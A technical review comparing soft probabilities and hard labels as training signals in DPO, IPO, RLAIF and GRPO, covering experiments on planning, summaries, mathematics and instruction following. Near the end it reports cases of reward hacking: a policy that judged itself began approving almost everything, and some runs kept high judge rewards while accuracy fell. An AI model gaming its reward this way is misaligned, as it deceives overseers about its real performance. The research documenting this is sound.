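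The largest difference in win rate, 66.2 against 35.7, overstates how much worse the text was. These win rates round each of the judge's probabilities to a win or a loss, so a small shift in quality can flip many close comparisons. When Furuta and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead, the figures were 54.3 for hard labels, 45.5 for targets and 55.9 for weights. The target method's 35.7 also looks unstable, because the method did better on the two smaller versions of Plasma Plan than on the full data against GPT-4, but worse on them against PaLM 2-L. They ran each setting only once, so part of the drop may be chance.

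Soft targets sometimes beat hard labels. A policy trained on Helpful and Harmless together had win rates against PaLM 2-L of 71.6 and 70.3 percent with hard labels, 72.7 and 72.4 percent with soft targets, and 74.1 and 73.7 percent with weights. On the original pairs, soft targets were within about a point of hard labels against PaLM 2-L on all three datasets, and weights were 1 to 2 points above hard labels. Most labels were near an extreme, so rounding them made little difference.

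### Better classification but weaker text

Furuta and colleagues also used the trained policies as classifiers, predicting which of two plans the feedback model would prefer. One plan in each pair came from PaLM 2-L and the other from a human, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Every method did well on the human plans, which resembled the training data. The policy trained on hard labels was 94 percent accurate on the human plans, but only 62 percent on GPT-4's and 66 percent on GPT-3.5's. The policy trained on soft targets had the best average accuracy.

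The method that learned the preferences best therefore produced the weakest plans. Furuta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and decoding. Soft targets train the policy to match the preference probabilities, but greedy decoding at test time produces the policy's most likely output. If the starting model's most likely text is mediocre, fitting mild preferences closely may leave that text the most likely.

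A synthetic problem with 100 possible actions illustrates this. The reward rises steadily from the first action to the last, and the training data have two peaks, one of them in the low-reward region. The policy trained on soft targets keeps its highest peak in the low-reward region, while the policies trained on hard labels and on weights move probability to high-reward actions.

### Why the outcome differs from the theory

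In theory, training with soft targets in DPO gives the same policy as fitting a reward model to the soft labels and then finding the best policy under the KL penalty. If this held in practice, poor results from soft targets in DPO would be equally strong evidence against soft labels in ordinary RLAIF. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), argues that the equivalence depends on an implicit assumption. Data coverage, greedy decoding and the choice of β are each reasons to expect the two methods to give different results here.

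The equivalence requires pairs that cover every response the policy might write, and a real dataset covers almost none of them. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses and preference data on only two. A policy can fit those preferences perfectly and still put much of its probability on the third response, even if the starting model would almost never write it. In reinforcement learning, the policy would write that response during training, and the reward model and the KL penalty would both act on it.

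*C2-DPO* derives the DPO loss from a problem that applies the KL penalty only to responses in the dataset. Under that problem's best policy, both the chosen and the rejected response tend to become less likely. Furuta and colleagues observed this in their runs, most strongly with hard labels and less with soft targets. They regard it as useful for open-ended writing because it moves the policy towards better responses outside the dataset. If so, hard labels did better partly because they moved the policy towards responses that the labels do not cover. This helped on plans, but nothing in the loss ensures that it will help on other tasks.

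Testing with greedy decoding can make an exaggerated score gap look like better learning. Suppose the starting model is three times as likely to write a short plan as a fuller one, and 60 percent of people prefer the fuller plan. With a β of 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the fuller plan by 1.5. The short plan is still twice as likely, so greedy decoding always produces it, while sampling would produce the fuller plan a third of the time. If the score gap were exaggerated enough to make the fuller plan more likely, greedy decoding would always produce the fuller plan instead.

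**The choice of β.** A smaller β would also put the fuller plan first, making it 19 times as likely as the short one at a β of 0.1. The policies in the synthetic problem effectively use a β of 1. The policy from soft targets may therefore be the right answer to the problem as set, and the others may find high-reward actions because they overstate the rewards. A lower β might have moved the peak for soft targets too.

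In the main experiments on the Anthropic and planning data, hard labels and targets used a β of 0.1, while weights used 0.3. Furuta and colleagues explain that weighting shrinks the effective β. For a label of 0.67, a β of 0.3 acts like one of 0.10. But β also multiplies the update to the policy's parameters. The two soft methods have the same factor at a gap of 0, so for every label the first updates were three times as large with weights as with targets. An optimiser that rescales its steps would cancel some of this difference.

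The paper reports a sweep of β on Plasma Plan for hard labels, which did best at 0.1, and for weights, which did best at 0.3. It reports no sweep for soft targets. On TL;DR, all three methods used a β of 0.5. Soft targets and hard labels tied, while weights were ahead by about 2 points on 1,000 prompts. The missing experiment is a sweep of β for soft targets that extends well below 0.1 and compares the policies at equal KL divergence.

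One of the paper's noise experiments also suggests that finite targets were not the only problem. Furuta and colleagues randomly flipped 30 percent of the hard labels on Plasma Plan. Averaged over the flips, each pair has a label of 0.7, so the expected loss has a finite target gap of 0.85. Yet the policy trained on these labels beat PaLM 2-L's plans 79.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.0 percent for clean soft targets. The policy may have fitted each flipped label separately instead of averaging over similar pairs, in which case the finite target would not have affected it. Either way, flipping 30 percent of the hard labels did less harm than replacing hard labels with soft targets, which is hard to explain by the information in the labels.

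### One model as teacher, examiner and reference

PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, judged the results, and wrote one response in every rebuilt pair and half of the reference responses. It also selected the final version of each policy from the last four checkpoints. A policy that learned PaLM 2-L's preferences, including any that people don't share, would therefore score well. Furuta and colleagues compared its judgments with people's on 861 pairs of plans and found 81 percent agreement, which is similar to other studies but doesn't rule out a bias shared by the labels and the evaluation.

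Plan length is one possible explanation for the win rates. The planning prompt's criteria ("well-ordered, complete, informative") could favour long plans. For two sample goals in the paper's appendix, the policy trained on targets wrote plans of 3 and 6 steps, the one trained on hard labels 6 and 8, and the one trained on weights 7 and 11. Two examples prove little, but the policies rank in the same order by plan length as by win rate, and the paper does not adjust for length.

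The significance tests are inconclusive because, with one training run per setting, they cannot measure how much results vary between runs. The direction of the effect is fairly consistent for weights, which also improved two other losses in the same paper. For targets, the evidence is strong only on the planning data.

The paper also proves that geometric DPO can come closer to the best policy than ordinary DPO does. The proof assumes that ordinary DPO overestimates the true score gaps and that geometric DPO shrinks them by exactly 2p − 1. The second assumption is doubtful late in training because geometric DPO's loss has no finite minimum.

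### Other ways to set the gap

IPO (identity preference optimisation) also uses finite targets, so it should fail too if finite targets are harmful in themselves. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed it to stop DPO's ratio from growing without limit, and it replaces cross-entropy with a squared error. With a hard label, the target for the log of the odds change is 1 / (2β). At a β of 0.1 this is 5, which means raising the odds of the chosen response by a factor of about 150. A soft version multiplies the log target by 2p − 1, where p is the label, which gives factors of 1.6 for a label of 0.55 and 90 for a label of 0.95. For the same two labels, conservative DPO's targets are factors of about 7 and 6 trillion.

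Furuta and colleagues tested soft and hard versions of IPO. Against PaLM 2-L, the soft version scored lower than the hard one on four of the six datasets, by at most 2.3 points, and higher on the other two, by 1.5 and 4.8 points. Soft targets therefore caused no collapse with this loss, although both versions scored far below ordinary DPO on the planning data.

Fisch and colleagues offer better evidence that finite targets can work. They first train an explicit reward model r on the preference pairs, then train the policy so that its implied gap d matches the reward model's:

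loss = (r(A) − r(B) − d)²

Each score gap corresponds to a soft label, so this is another way of using a probability as a target. Fisch and colleagues prove that this method leads to the best policy for the reward model, provided the pairs cover all possible responses.

They tested it on summaries, varying how often the longer summary won, from 20 to 80 percent of training pairs. A separate reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results. Unlike Furuta and colleagues, they tuned β for every version of DPO, over values from 0.01 to 100. Policies that matched a reward model beat DPO and IPO when half or more of the labels favoured the shorter summary. Matching a single reward model also did best when more than 60 percent favoured the longer one.

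On Anthropic's Helpful data, with no bias added, the advantage nearly disappeared. The policy trained to match a single reward model beat the starting model in 65.6 percent of comparisons, and DPO did so in 64.2 percent. In direct comparisons between the two, each won 48.2 percent of the time. This result makes it less likely that finite targets generally make a policy write worse, although the targets came from a reward model trained on hard labels rather than from a feedback model's probabilities.

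Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, also use soft targets in DPO. They group pairs by the policy's current confidence, measure how often its predictions disagree with the labels in each group, and smooth the labels by that fraction. If the policy's predictions disagree with 20 percent of the labels in a group, every label in that group becomes 0.8. They describe the results on models of 7 and 15 billion parameters as competitive with ordinary DPO. The smoothing depends on the policy's own predictions, so the experiment does not test whether a feedback model's probabilities help.

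Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, add a margin to DPO like the one Wang, Zheng and colleagues added to the reward model's loss. They tested it on steering film reviews towards positive sentiment, plotting average reward against KL divergence for many runs. With 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs, their method produced 100, 66 and 100 percent of the runs with the best trade-offs, respectively. This comparison shows whether a method gets more reward at the same KL divergence, which win rates alone do not show. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) and *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) continue this work.

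### What open pipelines keep

Current open pipelines appear to train on chosen and rejected responses without keeping probabilities. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 6* that DPO spread through open models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 from late 2023. It remains one of three training stages in both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the data used in the DPO stage of Olmo 3. In 125,000 pairs, the chosen response came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. No feedback model compared the two responses, so these pairs have no preference probability to use as a soft target. A GPT judge picked the responses in another 125,000 pairs, and the remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.

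*Olmo 3* (2025) also selects against near-ties, and reports that a high contrast between the two responses was critical for DPO to improve the model. Using better models to write the responses brought no gain at first. The judged pairs became useful once the developers chose them to maximise the difference in quality. Most soft labels for such pairs would be close to 1 anyway, so rounding them should lose little.

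In some DPO data, the contrast between responses may also matter more than which one is correct. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers to mathematical problems. The model scored 57.3 percent when the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong, and 56.6 percent when the two were swapped. Because the swap lowered the score by only 0.7 points, a precise probability that one answer is correct is unlikely to add much. This result may not carry over to preferences about tone or harm.

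Common software also makes hard labels the easy choice. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a widely used training library that implements conservative DPO through a single label-noise setting, between 0 and 0.5, with a default of 0. The setting applies the same amount of smoothing to every pair in the dataset. A developer would have to supply a modified loss to train on a different probability for each pair.

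## What happens when the feedback model's probability is itself the reward?

A developer can also use the feedback model's score directly as the reward. The feedback model scores each response as soon as the policy writes it during training, so the developer doesn't need stored labels or a reward model trained on a fixed set of pairs.

Thresholding has a different effect when the feedback model's probability is itself the reward. A reward model trained on hard labels can give two responses scores that differ by any amount. When the probability is the reward, two responses' rewards differ by at most 1, with or without thresholding, because a probability lies between 0 and 1 and thresholding sets it to 0 or 1.

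A soft reward trains the policy to maximise the average probability that its responses are good, while a thresholded reward trains it to maximise the share of responses that score above 0.5. Improving a response from 0.55 to 0.95 raises the soft reward by 0.4 and leaves the thresholded reward unchanged. Improving it from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the soft reward by 0.1 and the thresholded reward by 1. In basic policy-gradient training, a sampled verdict has the same average effect as the soft reward but adds noise, as sampled labels do.

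Thresholding the probability at 0.5 could help if the feedback model is easy to fool, because once a response passes the threshold, the policy gains nothing by making the feedback model more confident in it.

### Direct RLAIF

Lee and colleagues introduced a version of this design called direct RLAIF. They ask the feedback model to rate a single response from 1 to 10, average the ten possible scores weighted by the probability the model gives each, and rescale the result to between −1 and 1. If the model puts 0.6 on a score of 7 and 0.4 on 8, the average is 7.4 and the reward is 0.42. A hard version would use only the most likely score, 7, for a reward of 0.33.

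The main motive for using the feedback model's probability as the reward was a problem called staleness. A reward model usually learns from the starting policy's responses. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Developers can retrain the reward model periodically, but this takes time. A general-purpose feedback model was never fitted to the starting policy's responses, so it avoids this particular problem.

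On summaries, human raters preferred the direct RLAIF policy to the starting model 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a policy trained through a reward model with labels from the same small PaLM 2 model. When raters compared the two policies with each other, they preferred direct RLAIF 60 percent of the time. On helpful dialogue, they preferred direct RLAIF to the starting model 66 percent of the time, even though the feedback model and the starting model were the same checkpoint.

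The 60 percent figure isn't evidence that soft scores are better than hard ones, because both policies learned from soft judgments. Lee and colleagues did not train a policy on the most likely score alone. They suggest that the gain came from avoiding stale scores and from skipping the reward model, which makes errors when it imitates the feedback model. Both changes were made at once, and the feedback model also rated one summary at a time instead of comparing two.

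### How comparing responses in groups changes the reward

Many recent training runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, often eight, and the algorithm compares their rewards with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows a group of four.

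| Response | Soft reward | Advantage | Thresholded reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | −0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −1.31 | 1 | 0 |

When all the responses to a prompt receive the same thresholded reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often on easy and hard prompts. If the feedback model accepts 90 percent of the policy's responses to a prompt, all eight responses in a group will pass 43 percent of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement learning runs, describes this missing signal as its most repeated failure and recommends continuous rewards wherever possible. Nearly all its runs used programs to check answers, however, so it provides little evidence about whether a language model's probabilities work well as continuous rewards.

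Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward in a group by 10 leaves the advantages unchanged and no longer weakens the KL penalty. Recalibration also matters less, because temperature scaling now changes only the relative spacing of the rewards.

The same division can turn noise into a strong signal. Rewards of 0.990, 0.991, 0.992 and 0.993 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the feedback model is almost certain about every response, the tiny differences may reflect only wording, but the policy still receives a full-sized update. Thresholding would give those four responses no update, which is probably better.

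A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Small differences then stay small, and the spacing of the probabilities affects the size of the update.

### A test with a calibrated judge

*Calibrated Decision Rewards*, from November 2026, tests whether better probabilities lead to a better policy by using Dr. GRPO in training runs that differ only in the reward. The policy, a small open model called Qwen3-1.7B, trains on 5,584 competition mathematics problems for 100 steps, with 32 problems and eight answers per problem at each step.

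Two of the rewards come from judges that estimate the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the reference answer. One judge is an ordinary 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the probability read from its option tokens. The company FuturixAI built the other by training the same Qwen model to answer multiple-choice questions through a separate output head. The paper's authors work for FuturixAI, so they were testing their own product.

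Two other rewards are controls. One is a coin flip, included because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards. The other is based on the answer key: 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems.

| Reward | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.2% | 72.2% |
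| Coin flip | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 74.8% | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's judge | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 74.4% | 76.9% |

Both judges clearly improved the policy, and the coin flip did not. The two judges differ by 1.3 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 3.1), and the ordinary judge was ahead halfway through training. Each reward had only one training run, and evaluating one checkpoint twice gave results almost a point apart. The researchers therefore make no claim about which judge trains the better policy.

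The researchers averaged both judges' probabilities over the two option orders and corrected them with a Platt fit on the same 1,024 labelled answers, so the comparison is also not between a calibrated judge and an uncalibrated one. The judges differ in their underlying models. A new output head trained on the original Qwen model's internal states still judged answers less well than FuturixAI's model, so the company's training must have changed more than the output head.

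The run rewarded by the answer key is the most informative for choosing between soft and hard rewards. The key gives only 0 or 1, so the model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, as happened in 57 percent of groups. The run still did as well as the one with the best soft reward, so accurate hard verdicts were evidently enough on these problems. But a judge makes errors that the answer key does not, and the paper includes no run in which either judge's probabilities were rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding the FuturixAI judge's probabilities might have done little harm, since they separated right answers from wrong ones very well.

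### Does calibration last while the policy changes?

A judge that is well calibrated before training can become unreliable once the policy's answers change. The same experiment measured this by checking all 25,600 answers in each run against the answer key. Neither judge was calibrated on answers from this policy, because the 1,024 labelled answers came from four other models.

FuturixAI's judge had an ECE of 0.074 on the policy's answers, about half the ordinary judge's 0.141. Its Brier score was also better, at 0.077 against 0.106. Throughout training, the average reward it gave stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign that the policy was learning to exploit it. The ordinary judge's average reward was 0.09 to 0.13 below true accuracy.

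Halving the calibration error had no clear effect on the policy, partly because the algorithm subtracts the group mean, which removes any error that is the same for every answer to a problem. If a judge scores all eight answers 0.1 too low, its ECE gets worse but the advantages don't change. The policy does benefit from a better ranking within the group. When only one of the eight answers was correct, FuturixAI's judge ranked it first 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the ordinary judge. But a Platt fit with a positive slope never changes that ranking, so the higher rate comes from the judge's ability to recognise correct answers, not from its calibration.

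The judge was less well calibrated on harder problems. The researchers trained another policy for 50 steps on the 1,758 problems that the starting model usually failed, using a reward that also gave partial credit for the steps before a solution's first error. The judge's average probability of correctness was 0.28, but only 17 percent of answers were correct. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, whereas the answer key would give 1 and 0, a much larger difference. Accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1 percent, compared with 75.3 percent when training used the answer key, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

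The best result in that experiment, 75.7 percent, came from combining a hard reward with a soft one. Answers that matched the answer key earned 1, and wrong answers earned partial credit from the judge. This gave the policy something to learn from when all eight answers were wrong, but the gain over using the answer key alone was again too small to be conclusive.

### Probabilities and verdicts from the same judge

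In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of soft and hard rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on exam questions, using a judge that compares the end of each response with an expert's reference answer and replies yes or no. The hard reward is the judge's reply, which they describe as sampled. The soft reward is essentially the judge's probability of yes.

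The experiments used two judges, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger model's verdicts, with three reinforcement learning algorithms. The table gives accuracy on 6,000 college-level questions from many subjects. The untrained policy scored 15.0 percent.

| Algorithm | Judge | Hard reward | Soft reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 72B | 26.6% | 30.3% |
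| REINFORCE | 7B | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| RLOO | 72B | 28.4% | 30.6% |
| RLOO | 7B | 28.1% | 30.0% |

Soft rewards did better than hard rewards in four of the six comparisons, by 2 to 4 points. On school mathematics, the two were always within a point of each other. Su and colleagues think this is because the judge's probabilities for mathematical answers were already close to 0 or 1. Its probabilities were less extreme on the other subjects, where matching a response to a reference answer is harder.

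Sampling noise in the hard rewards might explain the gains. Reward scale can't, because the researchers divided the rewards by their standard deviation in every run. The gains also depended on the algorithm, and each setting has only one reported result, so some of these differences could be chance. The judge could also see the right answer, which makes its task much easier than a feedback model's usual task of deciding which response is better.

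A graded reward helps only if its grades measure quality. Su and colleagues also tried a graded reward that involves no judge, based on the word overlap between the response and the reference answer. In all six comparisons, it did 4 to 16 points worse than a simple check for whether the response contained the reference answer.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where probabilities worked less well as rewards than yes-or-no verdicts. For each science question, a judge checks the response against about seven criteria, and the reward is a weighted average of the results. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, written yes-or-no verdicts raised the policy's score from 0.232 to 0.594. Probabilities from a linear probe on the same model raised it only to 0.506, although the probe agreed with GPT-4o's reference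 labels far more often than the written verdicts did.

Smaller probes did better, and one on a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the best policy, with a score of 0.643. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many responses nearly the same extreme reward, so rewards varied little within each GRPO group. Standard GRPO would enlarge the remaining differences without making them more reliable. The hard verdicts had less of this problem, perhaps because averaging seven of them already gives a graded reward. The probe and the written verdicts often disagree, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of thresholding, which could have been tested by rounding the probe's own probabilities.

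Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, used as the reward the probability that a judge answers yes when asked to assess a solution, and set any probability below a cut-off to 0. They emphasise that this reward beat checking against known answers when the judge's reward was applied to many more training problems. On the same set of unlabelled school problems, however, a 125-million-parameter policy reached 33.1 percent with the judge's probability and 36.0 percent when a program checked its answers against GPT-4's. On past competition problems, with a different policy and judge, the probability did slightly better than the answer key. Neither experiment tested a reward that converted the judge's probability to a hard label of 0 or 1.

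In some runs that used only judge rewards, accuracy fell sharply while the rewards stayed high. Adding problems with known answers prevented this. A soft reward therefore doesn't protect against a policy that learns to exploit the judge.

### Graded rewards from hard verdicts

A reward can give partial credit without using probabilities. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) breaks each prompt into a checklist and rewards the share of items that a judge marks as satisfied. If a user asks for three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel", a response that meets two of the three requirements earns 0.67.

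Averaging the judge's verdicts over K items reduces noise in the reward. If the errors on different items are independent, the variance of the reward is at most 1/(4K), or about 0.03 for eight items, compared with up to 0.25 for a single verdict. Individual items may also be easier to judge than whole responses. One judge recognised 87 percent of satisfied items but only 48 percent of fully correct responses. However, partial credit rewards incomplete work, since a response that fails one of eight requirements still earns 0.88. Unlike a feedback model's probability, this reward measures completeness rather than the judge's confidence, so 0.67 means that the response met two-thirds of the requirements.

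With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter policy improved from 73.9 to 85.0 percent on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. When the reward came instead from a program that checked the instructions exactly, the score rose to 88.9 percent. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two rewards on long answers to factual questions. One was the share of supported claims, and the other was 1 only when the judge found every claim supported. The graded reward was marginally better for the accuracy of individual claims and had a smaller advantage for whole responses. The paper's main results use the hard reward.

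Dash and colleagues also let the policy judge its own responses while it trained. The policy could then raise its reward by judging more leniently, and it began to approve almost everything. Its score on IFEval fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps. Training it on labelled verdicts and penalising unwarranted approval prevented the collapse, and the best version reached 77.0 percent. In Lee and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the feedback model started as the same checkpoint as the policy but stayed fixed, so the policy could not raise its reward this way.

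Recent large models also rely on judges for tasks that a program can't check. According to the literature survey in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, DeepSeek-V4 acts as its own judge, guided by written rubrics, instead of using a conventional reward model. Kimi K2 also judges itself, through pairwise comparisons. Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and ranks responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons, so its ranking comes from hard verdicts. None of the three reports states whether the judge's scores are calibrated, and the Kimi K2 report lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work.
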